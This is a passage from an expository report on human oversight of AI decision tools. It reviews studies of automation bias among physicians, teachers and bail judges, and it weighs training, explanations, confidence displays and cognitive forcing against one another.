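If overseers can learn so much from one failure, they might learn what they need from daily work. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half less so. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically to the treatment.

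In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it, whatever their label. The correct effectiveness rating was therefore 50, and the 105 physicians rated the treatment at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. They treated 89% of the first group and 56% of the second, so the AI's mistake left many patients without a treatment that would have helped them. After all 60 patients, the physicians still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5. In the second experiment, the treatment had no effect. 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero, but the 118 physicians rated it at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other.

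Part of the explanation may be that physicians who followed the AI saw little evidence against it. A physician who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients has only three untreated ones to compare them with. She sees about 70% of her treated patients recover, and the ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 may simply reflect that raw recovery rate. But this can't be the full explanation, because in the second experiment the physicians left most of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, which gave them a fair comparison, and they still rated a useless treatment as moderately effective.

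The physicians also had some reason to defer. They knew nothing about the disease, the treatment was new, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds not to. Vinas and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate such sensible deference from bias, but argue that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings. Laypeople had behaved the same way in the team's earlier study, so a medical degree by itself didn't help.

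Unlike these physicians, who saw every outcome within seconds, a loan officer rarely learns how her decisions turn out. Bail judges have a similar problem even after years of working with risk scores, because they can't find out whether a defendant they detained would have returned to court. Someone else has to compare the system's predictions with outcomes for each type of case and show overseers where the predictions were wrong.

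### Losing the skill to check

Working with AI may also erode the skill an overseer needs to judge it. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen, then used it for some procedures and not for others. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that when doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

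The study can't establish that AI caused the fall of six percentage points in three months, though it would be alarming if it did. The study was observational, the patients before and after differed somewhat, and it didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so overwork may explain the fall. The rate of advanced adenomas, which matter most, didn't change.

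Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after removal was no better than the rate before AI. The six experienced doctors' rates over the three periods were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant change. AI therefore helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group showed a measurable gain or loss of skill afterwards.

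Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when their unaided performance fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian null result is also less reliable for the beginners, some of whom performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. They had gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

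A common suggestion is to have staff do part of their work without AI to keep their skills fresh. The Polish result casts doubt on this, because those doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, however, detection without AI held up throughout. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and detected invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. It raises the possibility that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, a doctor could keep her skill and still oversee the system badly whenever it is on.

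### What training costs and where it works best

Suppose a bank has 200 loan officers and a quarter of them leave each year. A 20-hour course takes 4,000 hours to give to everyone at first, then 1,000 hours a year for newcomers. If the bank updates its scoring system four times a year and gives each officer a four-hour refresher each time, that adds 3,200 hours a year. The officers could review 84,000 applications, at three minutes each, in the 4,200 hours that training takes each year. But those hours are less than 2% of their working time, so time alone is a weak argument against training.

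The harder problem is knowing what to teach after each update. Someone has to test the new version and find out how it fails before anyone can write the lesson. Once the bank knows that the score runs too low for people who changed jobs, it can usually correct the score or send those applications to a separate queue for full review, which is better than teaching 200 people to remember the problem. Lessons on known failures make most sense as a stopgap, for instance when an outside supplier controls the system and needs months to repair it.

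Training can also backfire by making people suspicious in general. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions, a course that raised the overseer's detection rate from 60% to 70% would let her catch 200 more errors. But if it also led her to override 5.2% of correct outputs instead of 5%, she would make 196 more false overrides, nearly cancelling the gain. Researchers can't detect this problem from a trial that reports only how many errors people caught, or from a survey showing that their trust in AI fell.

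The spacecraft students learned quickly because they had a narrow task, could get every reading they needed with one click, and were told within minutes what they had missed. Conditions are similar for someone checking a typed income against a pay slip, but not for someone judging whether a plausible score is too high, because nothing in the file settles that question and they learn the answer years later, if at all. An employer should expect a course to help with checking incomes and be sceptical of any promise that it will help with judging scores.

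Caruso and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every trial. An officer who is told all day that the system was correct may also become more reluctant to report errors. Planting known errors in her ordinary work avoids this, because it gives her regular practice on wrong outputs and immediate feedback on each one. If one file in 100 is a plant, she sees one or two a day and spends about 1% of her time on them. Since practice on one kind of failure helped so little with the other in the spacecraft simulation, the bank has to plant every kind of error it wants her to catch. If officers keep missing one kind after practice, the bank should find another check for it instead of relying on them.

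## Explanations, warnings and prompts at the moment of decision

A bank can also try to help its loan officer while she is deciding by changing what her screen shows beside the score. It might add an explanation. For an applicant who scores 41, the screen could list the facts that lowered the score most, such as only four months in the current job, or give the reasons in a few sentences. Image software often explains its answer by colouring the areas that influenced it. The bank could also add a confidence display, which shows how likely the answer is to be right as a percentage or a traffic light, or a warning that the system makes mistakes.

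Cognitive forcing changes the procedure to interrupt quick acceptance and make people think about the case themselves. In the view-first version, the officer reads the file and records her own decision before the score appears, and may then revise it. Other versions delay the score or show it only on request. An officer who has already formed a view should notice when the system disagrees. Seeing the score first may influence how she reads the whole file.

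### Explaining a wrong answer

By 2023, regulators were recommending explanations as a protection against model errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged which of three diseases was responsible. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with image-based explanations. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations.

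According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a clue that should have led clinicians to ignore the prediction. The 2.3-point difference between the two biased conditions could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Explanations may therefore have undone none of the bias's damage or more than half of it. Coloured highlighting also added little in a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding highlighting raised it to 88.5%.

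Language models can now give their reasons in sentences, which looks more promising. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

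Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong answers don't support this well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time. With the ranked list, they followed the wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from cases that GPT-4 got right, which were also slightly more common in that version (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis). A hospital might reasonably adopt step-by-step reasoning to get more correct diagnoses, but it has less reason to adopt it to help radiologists catch more wrong answers.

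### When the system is better than its overseer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed that shortfall.

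The benefit of combining people with AI depended on which did better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 below it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface for several tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they reached only 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

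In the experiments, adding a person lowered accuracy on average when the system predicted better than the person. This is a problem for a bank that bought its scoring system because it predicts better than its officers.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a later reanalysis, offers more hope for explanations. It found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants got both explanations and this feedback, people working with AI tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (−0.48 to −0.11). Perhaps people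 need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations suggest that the AI is wrong.

None of those experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. Feedback also isn't always enough. The physicians Vinas and colleagues tested saw every patient's outcome and still relied on meaningless AI labels. For the loan officer, planted errors are the closest substitute for such feedback. A bank that provides explanations without planting errors is using the arrangement that did worst in the reanalysis.

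### What the overseer can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the person can only trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can trace it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the maze may still have a valid route, but she knows she has to work on this case herself.

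They sorted 29 published tests of explanations by whether the explanation allowed such a check. It did in five tests, which covered mazes, trivia and other question answering, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. The other 24 included lending, pretrial detention, fraud detection and toxic comments, and most of their explanations listed or highlighted the features that had influenced the AI. In 21 of these, the person and AI together did not beat the better of the two alone. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

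The split may be too neat, because Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the studies. The line can also be hard to draw. Two studies of multiple-choice questions about long texts ended up on opposite sides. Still, their argument explains why clinicians got so little from a highlighted X-ray. A coloured patch shows where the evidence came from, but not whether the patient has pneumonia.

The same distinction applies within a single loan file. When an explanation reads "Monthly income: 210, from the pay slip on page 3", the officer can check the pay slip and see that the income is really 2,100. She has nothing to check the nine points against when it reads "Short employment lowered the score by nine points". That explanation may describe the model accurately and help a developer find a fault in it, but she can't tell from it whether this applicant will repay. An applicant who has worked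 in the same job for six years could correct the mistake about his employment at once, which is a reason to send him the explanation too.

Even when checking is easy, people may correct only part of an error. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made 8 the fair grade, and others saw only one, which made it 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own grade.

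When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average. Those who thought it came from an AI ended up about 0.3 points further away after statistical adjustment, a 22% larger gap. When the proposed grade was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

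Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the AI seem competent. This fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI whether the grade was harsh or generous. They also collected these ratings only after the teachers had graded. The effect of the label is better supported, because the researchers assigned it at random. It is unknown whether a similar bias would make reviewers less likely to correct wrongful loan refusals, but a bank can test this by planting both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals and counting how many of each the reviewers correct.

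### Warnings and confidence displays

A warning that looks the same on every case can't show an overseer which outputs are wrong. In signal detection terms, it may lower her threshold for overriding the AI, but it doesn't improve her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. This may be why a general warning helped so little in the cell-sorting experiment while the AI was running.

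A good confidence display adds information. Suppose that 2,000 of a bank's 100,000 decisions are wrong and the display marks 10,000 files as doubtful, including 1,200 of the wrong ones. In those files 12% of the decisions are wrong, compared with 2% overall, and the officer can read them in 500 hours instead of the 5,000 she would need for every file. The display shows a reassuring green light for the other 800 errors, so she will probably be less likely to question them than if there were no display.

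Qazi's team tested both kinds of prompt together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers derived the rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

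The trial can't show which prompt helped, but the traffic light seems more likely to have helped because it distinguished one case from another. The light was a second opinion shown as a colour, and any second opinion can share the errors of the first. Models from different families may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into another model's answer, but they may be worse at spotting the errors that language models make naturally, since they could make the same ones. A hospital should therefore test such a light on real past mistakes before relying on it.

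A general accuracy figure can also mislead once it is out of date. Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the heart-sound AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it fail. They suspect this figure led people to doubt their own judgement instead of the AI.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people online to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click before seeing the suggestion.

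When the AI had missed the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion from the start found the right one only 8% of the time. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%, but people who had no AI reached 49%, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to results. The three forms of forcing performed about equally well, so the study is not evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than the other two.

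In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 24 participants to classify each recording as normal or abnormal before seeing the AI's answer (the view-first group) and 24 to see the answer first. As the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero over four blocks of ten recordings, participants' average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% to 58%. In the last block, the view-first group scored 52% and the other group 65%. Since the AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, the view-first group must have ended up agreeing with it on 48% of the recordings, compared with 35% for the other group.

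The view-first participants lost accuracy by switching to the AI's answer. Their initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people can treat disagreement with a system they believe to be accurate as evidence against their own judgment. If so, making them commit to an answer first may only give them more occasions to doubt themselves.

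That doesn't establish that deciding first is harmful. The gap in the last block is about one recording in ten. Based on the reported spread of scores, its standard error is about 7 points, so a simple comparison of the two groups in that block isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. Over the whole experiment, the groups hardly differed. The last block was also unusual because the researchers had deliberately paired each sound with the visual display of another recording. More than a third of the participants were still students, and a real system would seldom fail so completely within 40 cases.

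The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, people whose AI was wrong did worse than people without AI, with or without cognitive forcing. The remaining difference may be due to what participants could check. Anyone who looked again at the meal could see the ingredient the AI had left out, whereas someone unsure about a faint murmur could only replay the same recording. Cognitive forcing probably works best when checking again can settle the question.

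When an AI is accurate, people benefit from switching readily to its answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed images and then saw the AI's answer. They switched to it in 79% of the 499 cases where it differed from theirs, and 96% of those switches led to a correct diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. But clinicians who switch this readily have little protection if the AI later starts to fail.

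Another risk of the view-first method is that a chatbot may simply repeat the officer's opinion if she types it in before asking for the AI's. In a sample of cases from *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of diagnosis with AI, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them, and 3% of the time when it had worked independently. The software should therefore store the overseer's first answer where the AI can't read it.

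### Choosing a design and noticing when it fails

Overseers' preferences and confidence are poor guides to what works. Participants in the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* asked for insight into how the AI reached its decisions. The request is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that such insight would help them find errors. Buçinca and colleagues found that the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy.

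An organisation can test a feature by switching it on for a random half of its cases, planting the same known errors in both halves, and comparing how often reviewers catch the errors and how often they override the system when it is right.

| Design choice | Where it makes sense | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that point to a source in the file | Errors that a document can expose | Overseers rarely open the source, or miss as many planted errors as they do without the reasons |
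| Highlighted features or weights | Developers looking for faults in the model | Overseers accept more outputs, including more of the wrong ones |
| Confidence shown for each case | Systems with enough known outcomes to test the display | Of the outputs shown as 90% certain, far fewer than nine in ten are right |
| A general warning | A short period after an update, while testers look for specific faults | False overrides rise and the detection rate doesn't |
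| Deciding before seeing the output | Cases that overseers can judge well unaided and check again | Overseers abandon right answers more often than they correct wrong ones, or enter the same first answer for nearly every case |

Making the loan officer wait 30 seconds on each of her 140 files would take 70 minutes, a sixth of her day. The bank could instead pick a random sample of files, ask her to decide those before seeing the score, and use her answers to monitor the system. In the heart-sound experiment, participants' first answers must have conflicted with the AI far more often as it failed, though few of them noticed. If people's first answers are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, the rate of disagreement rises from 26% when the AI is 90% accurate to 80% when it is always wrong. A program that counts disagreements could raise an alarm long before the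 rate reached 80%, without requiring the officer to notice the trend or trust her own judgement over the score.

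## Discretion to override a risk score: the evidence from bail

Bail judges have most of what the loan officer lacks. They have legal training and long practice, they can override a risk score for any reason the law allows, and the best-known score is simple enough to calculate by hand. If expertise, authority and a comprehensible system were enough for good oversight, bail judges should oversee risk scores well.

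Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge or court commissioner decides whether the arrested person can go home until the case ends. The judge can release him on a promise to return to court, known as release on own recognizance or, in Wisconsin, a signature bond. She can add conditions such as regular check-ins. She can also set cash bail, a sum he must deposit before he goes free. If he can't pay, he stays in jail even though no court has convicted him. The judge mainly weighs the risk that he will miss a court date and the risk that he will commit a new crime before the case ends.

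### How the Public Safety Assessment works

A pretrial risk score estimates these risks from a defendant's record. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures, uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a talk at MIT, Imai (2025) set out the PSA's point system and said that courts in more than 25 states used it. The table applies the points to an invented defendant, a 21-year-old arrested for theft.

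| Fact on record | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 |
| One earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 |
| Score from 1 (lowest risk) to 6 | 4 | 5 |

A third set of points produces a yes-or-no flag for violent crime, and this defendant doesn't get the flag. Each jurisdiction then uses its own table, called the Decision Making Framework, to convert the scores into a recommendation, so the same man could get different recommendations in two counties.

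A judge with the points table can see how much each fact affects the scores. Suppose the young man missed his court date because he was in hospital. Without the missed date, his scores would be 3 and 4 instead of 4 and 5. The judge can make this correction without knowing any statistics, but only if someone tells her he was in hospital.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of such a score in real bail hearings, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case she had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes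 the defence lawyer also told her about the defendant's job and family, or the prosecutor added details of the crime or record. Withholding the score at random let researchers measure what it added to this other information.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, in a paper that shares its title with Imai's talk. Judges departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they didn't see it and 24.5% when they did. Seeing it therefore led judges to follow it in about one more case in 18. In most of the remaining disagreements, the recommendation was cash bail and the judge released the defendant without it. Judges set cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups, so the score changed which defendants had to pay more than it changed how many did.

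Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of wrong decision: requiring cash bail from a defendant who would have behaved well if released without it, and releasing without cash bail a defendant who would then miss court or commit a crime. Seeing the score did not significantly change the rate of either.

The final results are in Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a report to the county. The score changed the commissioner's decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, like the young man in the table, 45% received a signature bond when she had the PSA and 58% when she didn't. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group were arrested for a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. The trial also found no significant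 change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as best guesses. The score separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it. Bail also seemed to deter very few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a signature bond but not under low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same under either. If that is right, even a perfect judge with a perfect score could hardly have lowered the crime rate by choosing between the two, though they could have spared many harmless defendants the cost of bail.

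The county kept the score anyway. Commissioners may use it but need not follow it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

### Other courts

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a larger trial in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first decision from paper files, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the PSA and 23.6% when they did. Even with the PSA, they set cash bail in about seven out of ten cases where the recommendation was release. The Dane County judges were more lenient than the recommendations and the Utah judges were much harsher, but both groups moved a little towards the recommendations when they had the PSA.

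Whether the Utah shift was an improvement depends on how much one thinks cash bail harms the people who have to pay it. Imai, Shin and colleagues calculated the results under many different assumptions about that harm. The more harm they assigned to bail, the more often decisions made with the score came out better. A court can't say whether its judges have improved until it decides how many unnecessary bail orders it would accept to prevent one crime.

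Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision in 2011. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Over time the judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with the releases.

Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing shows why a skilled overseer might reject an accurate prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who reoffend more often. Many judges consider young people less blameworthy, which is a legitimate consideration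 in sentencing. Counting these decisions as failed predictions underrates the judges, because they were not only trying to predict reoffending.

Dyevre (2026) reviews this literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This does not establish whether judges are right to ignore the tools as often as they do.

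### Comparing judges with the score alone

To tell whether an override was better than following the score, one has to know what would have happened if the judge had followed it, and often nobody can know. A defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a crime outside, so a judge who detains someone against the recommendation never learns whether he would have done either. A court that checks only the cases with known outcomes will find the mistaken releases but none of the mistaken detentions.

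Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose that in each group of 100 defendants, 60 would behave well if released. If judges without the score release 48 of the 60 and judges with it release 50, the score has reduced unnecessary detentions from 12 to 10. The researchers can observe the 48 and the 50 but not the 60. They can still calculate the reduction of two, because random assignment makes the unobserved number the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out when they subtract. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with and without the PSA in this way.

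Comparing judges with the score alone is harder because no defendant in Dane County had his bail set automatically. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the answer. Even so, they found that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' own decisions. The same was true of recommendations they generated with Llama 3, a 2024 language model, from the same facts the PSA uses.

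This result is weaker evidence of the judges' skill than it seems. The recommendation was cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judges set it in about 25%. A harsher rule produces more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judges do. In signal detection terms, the score and the judges had different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't isolate their sensitivity.

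Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) removed this difference in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by comparing judges with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city with a locally developed score, where 62 judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges had learned how the scoring worked and received the facts behind each score. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

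Suppose a judge releases 85% of her defendants. Angelova and colleagues compared the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among those she released with the rate expected if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Some of that second group were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so the judges dealt with similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the line to 100% release. They estimated that the misconduct rate for the whole population would be 14.7% if everyone were released.

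The method depends on that line being right, though other ways of drawing it gave similar results. Without the random assignment, the data would have been almost useless, because the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved.

### Whose overrides help

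On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to reject.

The better judges had served about as long as the others, so experience on the bench didn't explain the difference. The two groups also had similar demographics and political affiliations, but far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts used in the score.

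The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts outside the risk score. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings from pretrial staff, which predicted more. They were also more likely to set cash bail, while the better judges more often ordered treatment for addiction or counselling. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to race and other demographic factors, and the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

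The weaker judges also overreacted, by detaining more low-risk people, after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest, judging by the graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The extra detentions brought no detectable fall in misconduct among the people the weaker judges released.

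These judges are less likely to have been pursuing other goals than the Virginia judges, who were lenient with the young, because the city's law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. But the judges, though they had full discretion, worked under poor conditions. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there and the public defender gave only perfunctory information, so the judges had hardly anyone to tell them what the report had left out.

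A court can't reliably pick out the best 10% of judges and let only them override, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, even with about 600 cases each. The court can use the estimates to learn what share of judges do well, but not which ones. The loan officer handles 600 applications in less than a week, so her bank could collect enough cases to evaluate her individually. It would still have to assign applications to officers at random and wait to see which borrowers default.

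### Defaults, written reasons and feedback

If most overrides make decisions worse, a court could try to discourage them. It could start with the recommendation, which affects decisions beyond the information in the score. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. In Kentucky, bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

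Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, she can say that she followed the official advice. This protection may be useful when fear of blame makes judges too harsh, but it applies equally when the advice is wrong. A designer who makes a recommendation the default should therefore decide which error is worse and test whether the default reduces it, rather than treat higher compliance as a success.

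Judges can still resist a default. In New York City, the assessment recommended release without bail for 88% of people between 2021 and 2023, but judges granted it less often (Shang, 2025, *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*). *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives some reason to want more compliance. It found that judges who usually followed release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. Reoffending was no higher among their defendants, and racial disparities in detention were smaller. However, these judges had chosen to comply, so the comparison can't show how reluctant judges would respond to a rule that required them to comply.

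A court could also require written reasons for every override. Indirect evidence suggests that this alone would stop few bad overrides. Anwar and colleagues found that judges often departed from recommendations because they penalised criminal history and serious charges more than the score did. A judge could truthfully write "serious record" each time, even though the score already counts the record. The court should instead ask judges for a fact that the score leaves out and where they learned it, such as a place in a treatment programme confirmed by the clinic. This would still allow the overrides based on an out-of-state address.

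A requirement to justify overrides may also discourage overrides that release people more than overrides that detain them. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers could recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Perhaps the officers saw dangers that the algorithm missed. But a supervisor will be blamed for approving a release that ends in a violent crime, and probably won't be for approving a needless detention. A court that wants to correct the algorithm's overly harsh recommendations could therefore require reasons only for overrides that put someone in jail.

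Written reasons are more promising as data. The city's judges made about 6,800 overrides in three and a half years, or about 110 each, which is too few to assess each judge. If the court sorted the overrides by reason into ten types, it would have an average of 680 of each type and could find out which reasons predict good conduct. But it would have outcomes only for people whom judges released, and slightly more than half of the overrides were detentions. The court would need the comparison across judges to assess the detentions.

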